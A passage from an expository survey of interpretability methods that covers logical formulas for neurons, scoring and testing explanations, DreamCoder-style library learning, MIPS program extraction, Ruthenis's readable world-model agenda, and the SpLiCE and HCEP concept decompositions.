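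Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to fool the networks. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole", so they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, and several networks' answers changed to "grotto". In the language task, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". After they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction. Predicting such mistakes in advance is better evidence for a formula than its score, though Mu and Andreas picked these examples by hand.

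The formulas for the image network describe only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. Experiments in La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), blocked one range at a time and showed that the network's predictions also depend on weaker activations, so a complete definition would need to cover them. However, some of the labels for these weaker activations also appear in networks with random weights, so those labels may not describe anything learned.

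### Finding the best formula with certainty

For years, nobody knew how often beam search missed the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) answered this in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* with an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, within some limits on the formula's form.

The number of positions where the neuron fires is fixed, so the score depends only on hits and extras:

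IoU = hits / (|N| + extras).

The algorithm can put limits on both numbers without combining any masks. In the invented example, "water" has 50 hits and 30 extras. Suppose "river" alone has 40 hits and 20 extras. Then "water OR river" has between 50 and 90 hits and between 30 and 50 extras, depending on how much the two masks overlap. Its IoU must therefore lie between 50/150 = 0.33 and 90/130 = 0.69; the true value is 0.57. Concepts cannot overlap at positions with only one label, so the algorithm can calculate that part exactly, and only positions with several labels leave any uncertainty.

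For a formula that can still be extended, the algorithm also calculates the most that further concepts could add to its score. It always continues with the formula whose score has the highest upper limit. When it finds a formula guaranteed to reach a given score, it discards every formula whose upper limit is below that score, along with any longer formulas that could be built from it. Once no candidates remain, no other formula can score higher than the best one found.

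La Rosa and Gilpin compared this with a beam search that kept five formulas at a time, using up to three concepts per formula and a data set in which labels often overlap. Beam search's formula differed from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, but the losses in score were small. Among the ResNet neurons with different results, the optimal formulas had an average IoU of 0.077, compared with 0.073 for beam search. Some of the differing formulas had equal scores. Beam search therefore does well at maximizing IoU, at least for short formulas.

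Formulas with similar scores can have different meanings. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Under the first formula, the neuron ignores sinks that aren't white, whereas under the second it responds to sinks of any colour. Beam search missed the best formula because it had already joined "table" and "sink" and can't change an earlier step.

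The running time depends mostly on the labels. The table gives the average time per ResNet neuron, and the last column is a faster beam search that uses part of the new method:

| Labelled concepts | Optimal search | Plain beam search | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, never overlapping | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 847, never overlapping | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| 1,198, often overlapping | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

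At the slowest rate, processing all 512 neurons in the layer one after another would take about 34 days. The optimal search is even slower for neurons that no formula fits well, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

The guarantee covers only formulas that add one concept at a time and use each concept once. This rules out "exactly one of A and B", the step that made the chain for ten switches so short, because writing it with AND, OR and NOT requires using each concept twice. For a neuron that computes it, the search would return the best permitted formula, which could match the neuron poorly.

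### Scoring without outlines

Few data sets outline every object. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images. It measures how well a neuron's activation separates images that fit a formula from images that don't.

The score, called AUC, compares each image that fits the formula with each image that doesn't. It is the share of these pairs in which the fitting image activates the neuron more. Suppose two pictures of dogs give activations of 5 and 3, and two other pictures give 4 and 1. The dog picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. INVERT uses beam search to find the formula with the highest AUC, and a statistical test estimates whether the match could be due to chance.

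Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a class. On three image classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of these neurons, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. The comparison was probably unfair to Network Dissection, which needs object outlines but was given masks made from rectangular boxes. On two networks trained to outline objects, the methods were much closer, scoring 99% against 95% on one and 95% each on the other.

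Narrow formulas tend to have higher AUCs. When a formula could cover any share of the images, the best explanation of a neuron was usually a single class, which covers 0.1% of them. Bykov and colleagues therefore added a setting for the minimum share a formula must cover. Requiring broader formulas lowers the AUC, but allowing more concepts in each formula recovers some of the loss.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring methods for this kind of bias. They removed half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and separately added wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. IoU and four other scores passed, but AUC failed.

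AUC can stay high even when many labels are missing. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images, exactly the ones that show a pet. If half of the "pet" labels are removed, the neuron still activates more strongly on the remaining 50 labelled images than on 9,900 of the 9,950 unlabelled ones. The AUC stays above 0.99, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. INVERT could therefore define a pet detector as "dog" with almost no drop in its score.

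### Testing an explanation on new pictures

A formula can be tested on pictures that were not used to find it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) takes a written explanation of a neuron and uses an image generator to make pictures of what it describes. It then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with those on a set of ordinary photographs. For output neurons, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct label and 0.44 to 0.49 with a random label.

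Kopf and colleagues then compared methods on neurons near the end of six networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels using a model trained on images and text, mostly scored well, reaching 0.96 and 0.95 on one ResNet-50. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, partly because the image generator can't make useful images from a description like "similar patterns". All the methods did worse on earlier layers in a separate test on ResNet-18.

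We can learn little about logical formulas from this, because Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to one concept per neuron. They also acknowledge that INVERT maximises AUC, one of CoSy's two measures, and three of them helped develop INVERT. CoSy's other measure, the difference in average activation, also failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. CoSy can expose an explanation that is simply wrong, but it may miss one that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to pets, because generated pictures of dogs would also strongly activate that neuron.

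### When a good match misleads

A search can only return words from its vocabulary. INVERT first labelled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that the network relied on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 pictures with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the data. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron and one that detects boxes are among the neurons most strongly connected to the output for "carton". Without the extra pictures, someone reading the formulas might have concluded that the network uses chameleons to identify cartons.

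*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) makes it easier to add words. The user lists concepts, and a segmentation model that can outline objects from a written description produces the masks. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18, these masks gave an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human outlines. For the weakest, the averages were 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. Automatic outlines therefore seem good enough for the search, but it can only find "vertical rails" or "Chinese text" if someone thinks to list them, which is a serious problem for concepts that nobody has named.

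Longer formulas can also fit accidents of the data, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that the added length can raise IoU artificially. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever the number of new hits divided by the number of new extras exceeds the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.1, about the average for ten-concept formulas, two new hits outweigh 19 new extras, so the search can keep adding concepts that the neuron hardly responds to.

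Mu and Andreas found that only 42% of the single labels were unique to one neuron, while every ten-concept formula was unique. They took this as a sign that the neurons are specialised. But a search over 10³⁴ formulas would probably find a different one for almost any two masks, even random ones. IoU also doesn't account for the length of a formula, although a single label from this vocabulary takes about 10 bits to specify and a ten-concept formula takes about 115.

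New data would help separate real patterns from accidents, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend never evaluating an explanation on the data that produced it. But if pictures of planes nearly always show sky, a new set of similar pictures won't show whether a neuron detects planes or only planes in the sky. To test that, someone has to find or make a picture of a plane without sky, such as one in a hangar.

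Even if a formula matched a neuron on every possible picture, that would not show that the network computes the formula. The neuron for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" may have no river detector among its inputs, and it may never calculate anything like "blue". The simplest formula for the car detector in InceptionV1 is "car", which leaves out the windows and wheels that the network uses. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. Researchers have to intervene on the network's parts to find out what it computes.

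Logic can also describe a network's computation exactly. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) describes Zhang and Bölcskei's method for translating certain ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. One version of "or" in this logic adds two truth values and caps the sum at 1, much as a neuron adds its inputs and applies a cut-off. The method first rewrites the network so that each neuron fits this logic, then translates the neurons one by one and joins the results according to the network's connections. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves exact translations for related logics, including from formulas back into neurons.

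These translations are faithful by construction and need no labelled pictures. But Zhang and Bölcskei's method produces a description that grows in proportion to the network's size, and its base terms are raw input values. For a network with millions of connections, the description would be about as hard to read as the weights.

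## Searching for programs and building a library of definitions

A formula search starts over for each neuron. Mu and Andreas needed ten concepts to describe a neuron that detects sports fields, but their search didn't save "sports field" as a term for later neurons. Their formulas also can't count, compare two numbers or repeat a step, all of which programs can do. A program search that saves useful pieces of its programs under new names builds a chain of definitions.

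### How a library grows

*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes *library learning* as rewriting programs that already solve some tasks so that their common parts become shared definitions and the whole collection gets shorter. The best-known system that does this is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It is old for this field, but it shows the whole cycle of searching for programs and building a library from them.

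Each task consists of examples, such as the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3]. In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that reproduce the examples, giving priority to programs that are short in its current language. In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that recur across the solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new commands. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to predict which commands a task will need, using both solved tasks and random programs made from the library. The cycle then repeats with the larger library.

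The abstraction phase looks for the library L that minimises

bits(L) + Σₓ min bits(ρₓ | L),

where ρₓ can be any rewriting, up to a fixed limit, of a program that solves task x. The first term is the cost of the definitions, and the second is the cost of the programs that use them. For example, a fragment of six symbols that occurs in four programs takes up 24 symbols. With a definition it takes up ten, six for the definition and one for each use. Defining a fragment that occurs only once would make the total longer.

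The common piece is often hard to see. DreamCoder had to double every number in a list in one task and subtract one from every number in another. Its first solutions were clumsy and had little visible overlap. After rewriting, both contain the instruction "apply some operation to every element", which programmers call *map*. Ellis and colleagues estimate that this example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. Listing them one by one would take centuries, so DreamCoder stores them in a compact structure with about a million nodes, which it computes in minutes.

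### Sorting a list in five calls

For its work on lists, DreamCoder had 109 training tasks and a starting language of general list commands. It added about 20 routines of its own. Three of them lead up to its solution for the sorting task, which is the last step of this chain:

1. *Filter* keeps the elements of a list that meet a condition.
2. *Maximum* uses *filter* to find the largest element.
3. *Nth largest* uses *maximum* to find the element at a given rank.
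4. *Sort* collects the *nth largest* for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

DreamCoder took these steps in this order without being told to, because each became easy to find once the earlier ones were in the library. After six cycles, it took less than ten minutes to find a sorting program with only five function calls. In the starting language, the same program has 32 calls and is very hard to read. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years, and they repeat this figure in the conference version (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021).

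The estimate looks plausible. In a separate comparison, the researchers' brute-force search tested up to 400 million programs in 24 hours, or about 4,600 a second. At that speed, it could test roughly 10⁸³ programs in 10⁷² years, which corresponds to about 400 alternatives for each of the 32 calls. That seems reasonable, since each call requires choosing a function and what to apply it to. But the estimate is for this particular program, and a shorter sorting program in the starting language would take less time to find. The ten minutes also leave out the earlier cycles. Training DreamCoder typically takes about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

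Library learning makes the search easier by shortening programs. The number of possible programs grows roughly as breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely options at each choice and depth is the size of the program. If the starting language has 20 commands and a program needs 32 of them, there are 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, combinations. If the library doubles the vocabulary to 40 commands but the program then needs only five, there are 40⁵, or about 100 million. The neural network reduces the number further by ruling out commands that look irrelevant to the task.

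On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Both the library and the neural network contributed to this gain. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that lacked one or the other. On drawing pictures and building block towers, no alternative solved more than 60% of the new tasks, while the full system solved nearly all. Deeper libraries also correlated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79), but depth and success both increase during training, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions.

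DreamCoder defines solutions to tasks rather than concepts inside a network. Someone could apply it to an SAE latent by using inputs as the questions and the latent's activations as the answers. Like a logical formula, the resulting program would describe only when the latent responds. DreamCoder would also need good base terms. Programs can easily handle lists of numbers, but a program for "wheel" that starts from pixels would be hard to find until the library contained something like edges and circles.

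### Libraries and language models

The best-known successors keep DreamCoder's cycle but replace some of its parts. Stitch speeds up the abstraction phase. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) describes Stitch as a greedy method for minimising description length, meaning that it takes the best available saving at each step. LILO combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs, and it documents the new routines automatically. *VeriBase* (2026) briefly describes this line of work. LILO's documentation could help a reader a great deal, but it needs checking because a description can sound right and still be wrong. An example is the label "nesting depth" for a signal that measures the share of open brackets.

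Other systems build libraries of lemmas, which are small proved statements. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas and retrieves or adapts them for later proofs. DreamProver follows a wake–sleep cycle like DreamCoder's and merges related lemmas into more general ones. LEGO-Prover keeps only verified lemmas, but definitions of a network's concepts lack this safeguard.

A library also depends on which solutions the search happened to find. If two tasks could share a routine but the search solves one of them in an unusual way, the routine will be missing from that solution, and simple rewriting may not recover it. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* avoids this by combining search and library building. The problem is then to decide whether there is a library with which every task has a solution, even if no one has found that solution yet. For some versions of this problem, an algorithm can always determine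 the answer, though not necessarily quickly.

Another difficulty is that the library that best compresses past programs may not suit future ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* studies how people and language models form abstractions one at a time, before they know what the next task will be. A library for a network's concepts would have the same problem, because definitions that fit the first thousand latents well could be a poor starting point for the rest.

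### From a trained network to a Python program

MIPS starts with a network that has already learned a task and writes a program for it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested it on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory called the *hidden state*. If hᵢ is the memory after item i, xᵢ is the item and yᵢ is the output, then

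hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

The functions f and g are themselves small networks, and MIPS has to replace both with readable formulas.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. Even then, the weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights give the same behaviour. For instance, mixing the numbers in the hidden state together doesn't change the output if f and g are adjusted to undo the mixing. MIPS uses this freedom to choose weights that make the hidden state's numbers interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers. For a task that adds up the last five numbers, this turned a program full of odd constants into one that stores the five numbers and adds them.

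Next, MIPS looks for discrete values in the hidden state. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four combinations of two bits. The extracted program defines them like this:

1. The new *digit* is 1 if an odd number of the old carry and the two input bits are 1.
2. The new *carry* is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

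This is how people add on paper, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues also used a program checker to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers the Python program, so it doesn't guarantee that the network would be right on untested inputs.

Nothing marks which cluster stands for which bit pattern, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits have 24 possible assignments, but four bits have about 21 trillion, so this search is feasible only for a small number of bits. For whole numbers, MIPS instead looks for an evenly spaced grid that the values fall on. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

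The last step is *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that reproduces a table of values. MIPS runs it on f and g separately, so it explains the network's components as well as its final answers. For bits, it compares several ways of writing the function and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula, then a brute-force search over combinations of ten basic operations. DreamCoder can also fit formulas to curves, with a penalty for every adjustable constant. On data from 2.3/(x − 2.8), it found a formula with only the two constants it needed.

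MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including running totals, binary addition and simple physics simulations, such as motion under gravity. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of each task, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. The 62 tasks include only those that networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on about half of the networks even though they all worked.

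Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no simple formula fitted the whole table, though in one case a person could still see the right formula. Other networks stored information as a continuous quantity, for example when they had to report which number had occurred most often so far. MIPS assumes a limited set of separate states, so it can't describe such a memory.

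The networks were also tiny. The largest hidden state needed for any of the 62 tasks had 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one, while GPT-2 uses at least 768 per token. By 2026, researchers had applied other methods to much larger models. VPD had decomposed a whole language model, and Gao and colleagues had read circuits for selected tasks in sparse models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, but neither produced a readable program for a whole network.

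### Measuring complexity in a language people read

MIPS translates an algorithm into symbols after ordinary training has found it. In September 2025, Thane Ruthenis proposed a far more ambitious version in the post *Research Agenda*, which aims to produce a readable model of the world. His motive is AI safety. He hopes such a model could help answer difficult scientific questions without anyone having to build an AI that pursues its own goals.

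Ruthenis starts from the observation that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand living bodies, economies and large computer programs. They do so by breaking each one into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole through its parts. He concludes that the world must allow such locally simple steps, because otherwise this approach would not work so well.

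He then argues that compression would discover these steps. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would store each piece of shared information only once. If thousands of texts mention dogs, it is shorter to describe dogs in general once and then add what is special about each dog. A powerful enough compression process would therefore find the concepts that organise the data, but they might be in a notation nobody can read.

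Ruthenis's solution is to measure description length in a language that people already know, such as Python. Python may be a poor language for describing the world, so the process may invent a better one, M. It then has to pay for the definition of M as well:

total length = bits(M, written in Python) + bits(data, written in M).

Suppose the data takes 10 billion bits in Python and 2 billion in M. Defining M then reduces the total length if the definition is shorter than 8 billion bits. The process would still select the shortest definition, which Ruthenis expects to be a chain of locally simple definitions starting from Python. A neural network could also serve as the definition, but each of its weights would add to the length. If the world has the structure he expects, a chain of definitions should be shorter.

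A reader would start with any unfamiliar term and trace it back to a definition they can understand directly. Suppose the model contains `term_9041`, whose definition uses `term_377`, whose definition uses `term_12`. `term_12` is plain Python that replaces each number in a list with the average of itself and its neighbours. From there, the reader works forwards. `term_377` repeats the averaging many times, and `term_9041` applies `term_377` to a list with a single large number in the middle. The number spreads out and flattens, much as heat spreads from one hot point in a metal bar. The reader can then use all three terms to understand others.

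Ruthenis expects this to be hard, and compares it to understanding a huge computer program while learning new physics from a textbook. But he thinks it would be much easier than what researchers face now, when they have no entry point.

### Factoring out what variables share

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes a method for finding the hierarchy. The method starts with a set of variables, each of which might describe one object or one particle. For every group of variables, it creates a new variable containing the information that all members share. It then removes anything that a larger group also shares, so that each piece of information stays only at the highest level where it applies. Finally, it deletes any empty new variables and arranges the rest according to which groups contain which others.

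For example, suppose three photographs have the same lighting, which takes 4 bits to describe. Photographs 1 and 2 also show the same breed of dog, which takes 6 bits, and each photograph has another 10 bits of its own details. Describing the photographs separately takes 20, 20 and 14 bits, or 54 in total. The method finds 4 shared bits for the group of all three. For photographs 1 and 2 it finds 10 shared bits, removes the 4 for lighting, and keeps 6. The other pairs share only the lighting, so nothing remains once those 4 bits are removed. The new description takes 4 + 6 + 30 = 40 bits.

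The resulting pieces are not always concepts by themselves. In Ruthenis's example of a toy shop, one level describes products in general, and the next contains only what has to be added to "product" to get "toy". This addition may mean nothing on its own, so the reader has to combine it with everything above it to get a readable concept. A latent in a Tree SAE has a similar problem, because its own weights encode only how it differs from its parent.

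Shared information also isn't enough to describe every pattern. Ruthenis imagines a grid of 10,000 cells in which eight neighbouring cells are on. The shape they form is what he calls *synergistic* information, because it belongs to the group and can't be learned from any single cell. He therefore adds a variable for every group that contains as much information as possible about the whole group and none about any smaller part of it, then applies the factoring method to the enlarged set.

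This causes trouble with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two independent random bits contain 2 bits of information. Their XOR shares no information with either bit alone, so the method adds it as a third variable and the factoring step removes nothing. The final description takes 3 bits for a system that contains 2, even though the method aims to find the shortest description.

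The waste grows quickly with more bits. Ten independent switches form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group gets a variable that records whether an odd number of its switches are on. No two of these variables share any information, so the method uses 1,023 bits to describe ten. The chain for the same ten switches needed nine short definitions.

Ruthenis admits that the problem is serious. He suggests counting a system's rules as information too, so that the total to be described is more than 2 bits, but warns that this idea may be confused. A commenter proposed a simpler fix: record that the third variable follows from the other two. This amounts to adding a definition, "Z is the XOR of X and Y", after which the value of Z takes no extra bits to describe. Ruthenis found the idea somewhat inelegant but workable, and it seems the better option for anyone who wants a definition chain.

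The method closely resembles *partial information decomposition*, a theory that divides information into shared, unique and synergistic amounts. But the theory only measures these amounts, whereas Ruthenis needs actual variables. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the information that several variables share, and another commenter pointed to a recent proof that seems to rule out a general version of the theory in which no amount is negative.

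### Would the cheapest chain be readable?

DreamCoder provides some of the best evidence that short definitions in a known language can produce a more suitable one. Ellis and colleagues gave it numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with simple arithmetic and list commands. It first defined basic vector operations, such as addition and length. It then used these to build a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of distance, which covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. This is Ruthenis's idea on a small scale, since DreamCoder penalizes length in a known language and builds a more suitable vocabulary on top of it.

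But the laws came from revision sheets for physics exams, so people had already separated each law from the rest of the world and chosen its quantities. Human science is biased evidence in the same way, because textbooks mostly cover subjects that people managed to break into simple steps. People can also recognise a face or a grammatical sentence without being able to say how. Ruthenis accepts that some human concepts may not break down completely, but thinks it would be good enough for people to understand a model as well as they understand their own concepts.

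The shortest description may also leave out the concepts we care about. In a world with simple and fully predictable laws, it could consist of just the laws and the starting state, with no mention of dogs or economies, because a computer could work out everything else given enough time. This matters less for realistic data such as a collection of texts, because nobody has the starting state of the world, and a compressor has to use whatever regularities it can find in the texts.

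A deeper problem is that the length measure counts the total length of the chain and ignores the difficulty of each step. Suppose one chain has ten definitions of 100 bits each, while another defines the same concept in a single step of 900 bits. The second is shorter, so the process would select it, although the first is far easier to follow. Ruthenis argues that if people eventually discovered the new language themselves, they would do so through a series of small steps, each simple enough for someone to find. That shows a readable chain exists, but the shortest chain may be a different one. He expects some "code-golfing", meaning programs that are short but hard to read, and hopes practical adjustments will deal with it.

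The process could limit the length of every step, or penalize long steps more than short ones. It would then use some extra bits to make the description more readable. This seems sensible, but it gives up the claim that the shortest description is readable without any added constraint. The number of extra bits would depend on the data.

### Finding it in a feasible time

Ruthenis offers two reasons to think the search is practical. Human brains already build models of this kind with reasonable resources, and translating between programming languages adds only a fixed overhead. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as Shen's self-extracting archive shows, the fixed overhead applies to the length of a description, not to the time needed to find it, and finding it is the difficult part. The brain is better evidence, though brains don't write out their models in anything like Python.

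The factoring method is too slow as it stands. Ten variables form 1,023 non-empty groups, so adding the synergistic variables to the original ten gives 1,023 variables. The method then considers every group of those 1,023, about 10³⁰⁸ in all. Ruthenis says a practical version would need shortcuts for choosing which groups to try.

Those shortcuts run into a circular problem, which Ruthenis describes in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*. The same concept can appear in different places, as a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph or in a written description. To learn the concept "dog", the process needs many examples that it recognises as the same kind of thing, but it already needs the concept to recognise them. Ruthenis says the concept and the ability to recognise examples of it have to develop together, but he has no detailed method for this yet.

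One commenter objected that no algorithm can find the shortest description in general. Ruthenis replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary data, while the real world has special structure that a method could exploit. This is a fair answer for useful compression, which doesn't require the shortest possible description. But his argument for readability depends on the process choosing the shortest definition of its new language. If it finds only a fairly short one, that definition could be an opaque network that happened to be easier to find.

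Another commenter thought the plan would require a revolution in *program induction*, which tries to infer programs from examples. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes that field as far from solved after 30 years of research, although language models have become much better at programming since. Ruthenis replied that almost any ambitious project sounds impossible when viewed from the wrong field. Before cars existed, travelling at 120 km/h might have seemed to need a revolution in horse breeding. He plans to use other tools, including information theory and recent work on how high-level concepts summarise low-level details.

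The commenter was not convinced, pointing out that researchers in program induction have used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years, and asked what Ruthenis has that they lack. Ruthenis answered in private to avoid publishing what he thinks his advantage is, so readers can't judge it from the public posts. DreamCoder's results give some reason for caution. Starting from a minimal language, it needed about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 introductory-level programming exercises.

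### Choosing what to model

A different objection is that a good world model would need goals. One commenter argued that there are so many things to know that only an agent that wants something can decide which are worth studying. With wrinkled shirts, for example, someone could study how wrinkles form, look for mathematical patterns in them, or test whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool. The number of possible inventions is even larger.

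Ruthenis answered that people can choose the data, so a model meant for biology could learn from biological data alone. Ruthenis also argued that the model doesn't have to store every possible idea. Most people have never thought about a triangular light bulb, but they can imagine one immediately by combining "triangular" with "light bulb". If the model stores the parts, a human user can supply the goals and put the parts together.

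This works well for ideas that are easy to assemble once someone asks for them. It is less convincing for inventions that require a long search, because a person would have to guide the search through a huge number of combinations. Compression also selects the definitions that save the most bits, so a common but trivial pattern may get a definition while a rare but important one does not.

A third commenter cited Shane Legg's theorem that more powerful predictors have to be more complex, and doubted that such a model could be both powerful and interpretable. Ruthenis answered that something can be complex without being a tangle. Wikipedia contains far more than anyone can remember, but readers can look up one article and follow its links. This is probably his strongest reply, because only the individual steps of a definition chain need to be simple. A reader would still struggle if understanding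 one term meant following links through most of the library.

Someone else suggested studying the subject of interest directly. A person who wants to understand genetics can read a textbook, whose author aimed to teach rather than to be as brief as possible. Ruthenis thinks that general methods tend to work best in complicated fields, and he cites language models, which outperformed many systems that experts had designed for particular language tasks. But those models produce good answers without giving anyone a readable account of how they do it.

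## Tracing learned concepts back to familiar ones

Ruthenis wants to build a readable vocabulary from the ground up. Researchers who study an existing network usually start with a concept the network has already learned and try to connect it to terms that people know. Those terms can come from a word list, the network's own output or labelled data.

### Writing a vector as a sum of words

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Words and pictures therefore share one space, so it should be possible to write a picture's vector as a sum of word vectors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, do this without training anything. Their method, SpLiCE, takes a picture's vector z and returns a short list of words with weights w. If the columns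 of C are the word vectors, it minimises

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This looks like the loss of a sparse autoencoder, except that the dictionary is fixed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts it with DN-CBM, which learns its dictionary. A fixed dictionary needs no labelling afterwards, but its vocabulary limits what the method can find, as in a formula search.

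Bhalla and colleagues used the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a huge collection of picture captions. They dropped near-duplicates and any phrase whose vector was close to the average of its two words' vectors. They ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP places picture and text vectors in two separate regions of the space, so the team subtracted each group's average before comparing them.

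A typical picture gets 5 to 20 terms. At 7 bits per weight, ten terms take about 209 bits, compared with 3,584 for the 512 numbers of the original vector. Some lists are close to dictionary definitions. For example, pictures of curly-coated retrievers give "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". But pictures of monarch butterflies give "lilac flowers", because nearly half of the butterfly pictures the researchers checked contain purple flowers. The lists can therefore include things that tend to appear with the subject as well as descriptions of it, as with the Californian cities in the Android latent.

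The word sums keep much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures, and they do better than sums of random or learned directions. But they are poor copies of the original vectors, often no better than sums of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the part the word sums miss is mostly not about meaning. That is plausible, but gaps in the vocabulary would also make the copies poor, and the vocabulary clearly has gaps. Many classes in the ImageNet picture collection are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised the accuracy significantly.

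They also tested the lists by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of faces. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell from 97% to 96%. The weights on these words therefore carry much of the information about glasses. But the edit changes the sum that replaces CLIP's vector, so it can't show how CLIP arrived at "glasses".

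A flat list can also contradict itself, for example by including "vehicle" for a picture of a cat. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, prevent this by requiring the terms to form a path down a tree of concepts. Each dictionary entry is the difference between a concept's vector and its parent's:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

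Everything on the right cancels except "cat". If the dictionary contained ordinary vectors, the shortest description of a cat picture would be the single word "cat", which explains nothing. The search starts at the top of the tree and considers only the children of the last concept it chose. It keeps several partial paths at once in case an early choice was wrong.

This method, HCEP, needs a tree and labelled pictures. For ImageNet, the tree has 14 levels and comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. A class's vector is the average of its pictures' CLIP vectors, and a parent's vector is the average of its children's. On three picture collections, HCEP found the correct path more accurately than a flat search and classified about as well. With few pictures per class, it was better at both. The comparison favours HCEP because the score measures agreement with a path, and HCEP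 can only return paths.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the differences are almost perpendicular to the parent's vector, as if making a concept more specific left its general part unchanged. This is partly automatic, because if a parent is the average of its children, the differences add up to zero and their dot products with the parent's vector average zero for any set of pictures. Only the size of the individual dot products is informative.

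Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference between "polar bear" and "bear" might mean something like "white fur", but HCEP doesn't name or check it. The path gives the broader category but leaves the distinguishing property undefined, much like the links between latents in a tree.

### Asking a model to define its own vectors

SpLiCE needs a space that contains both words and pictures. A language model can write definitions itself if it can be made to treat an internal vector as a word. Matthew Watkins uses this approach to build *definition trees*. He takes a vector, such as the direction of an SAE latent, and inserts it into the prompt "A typical definition of ___ would be" where an ordinary word's vector would go. The model then completes the sentence, and a program follows several likely continuations instead of only the most likely one, which produces a tree. If "a person" has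 a probability of 0.6 and "who studies" follows it with a probability of 0.5, the branch "a person who studies" has a probability of 0.3.

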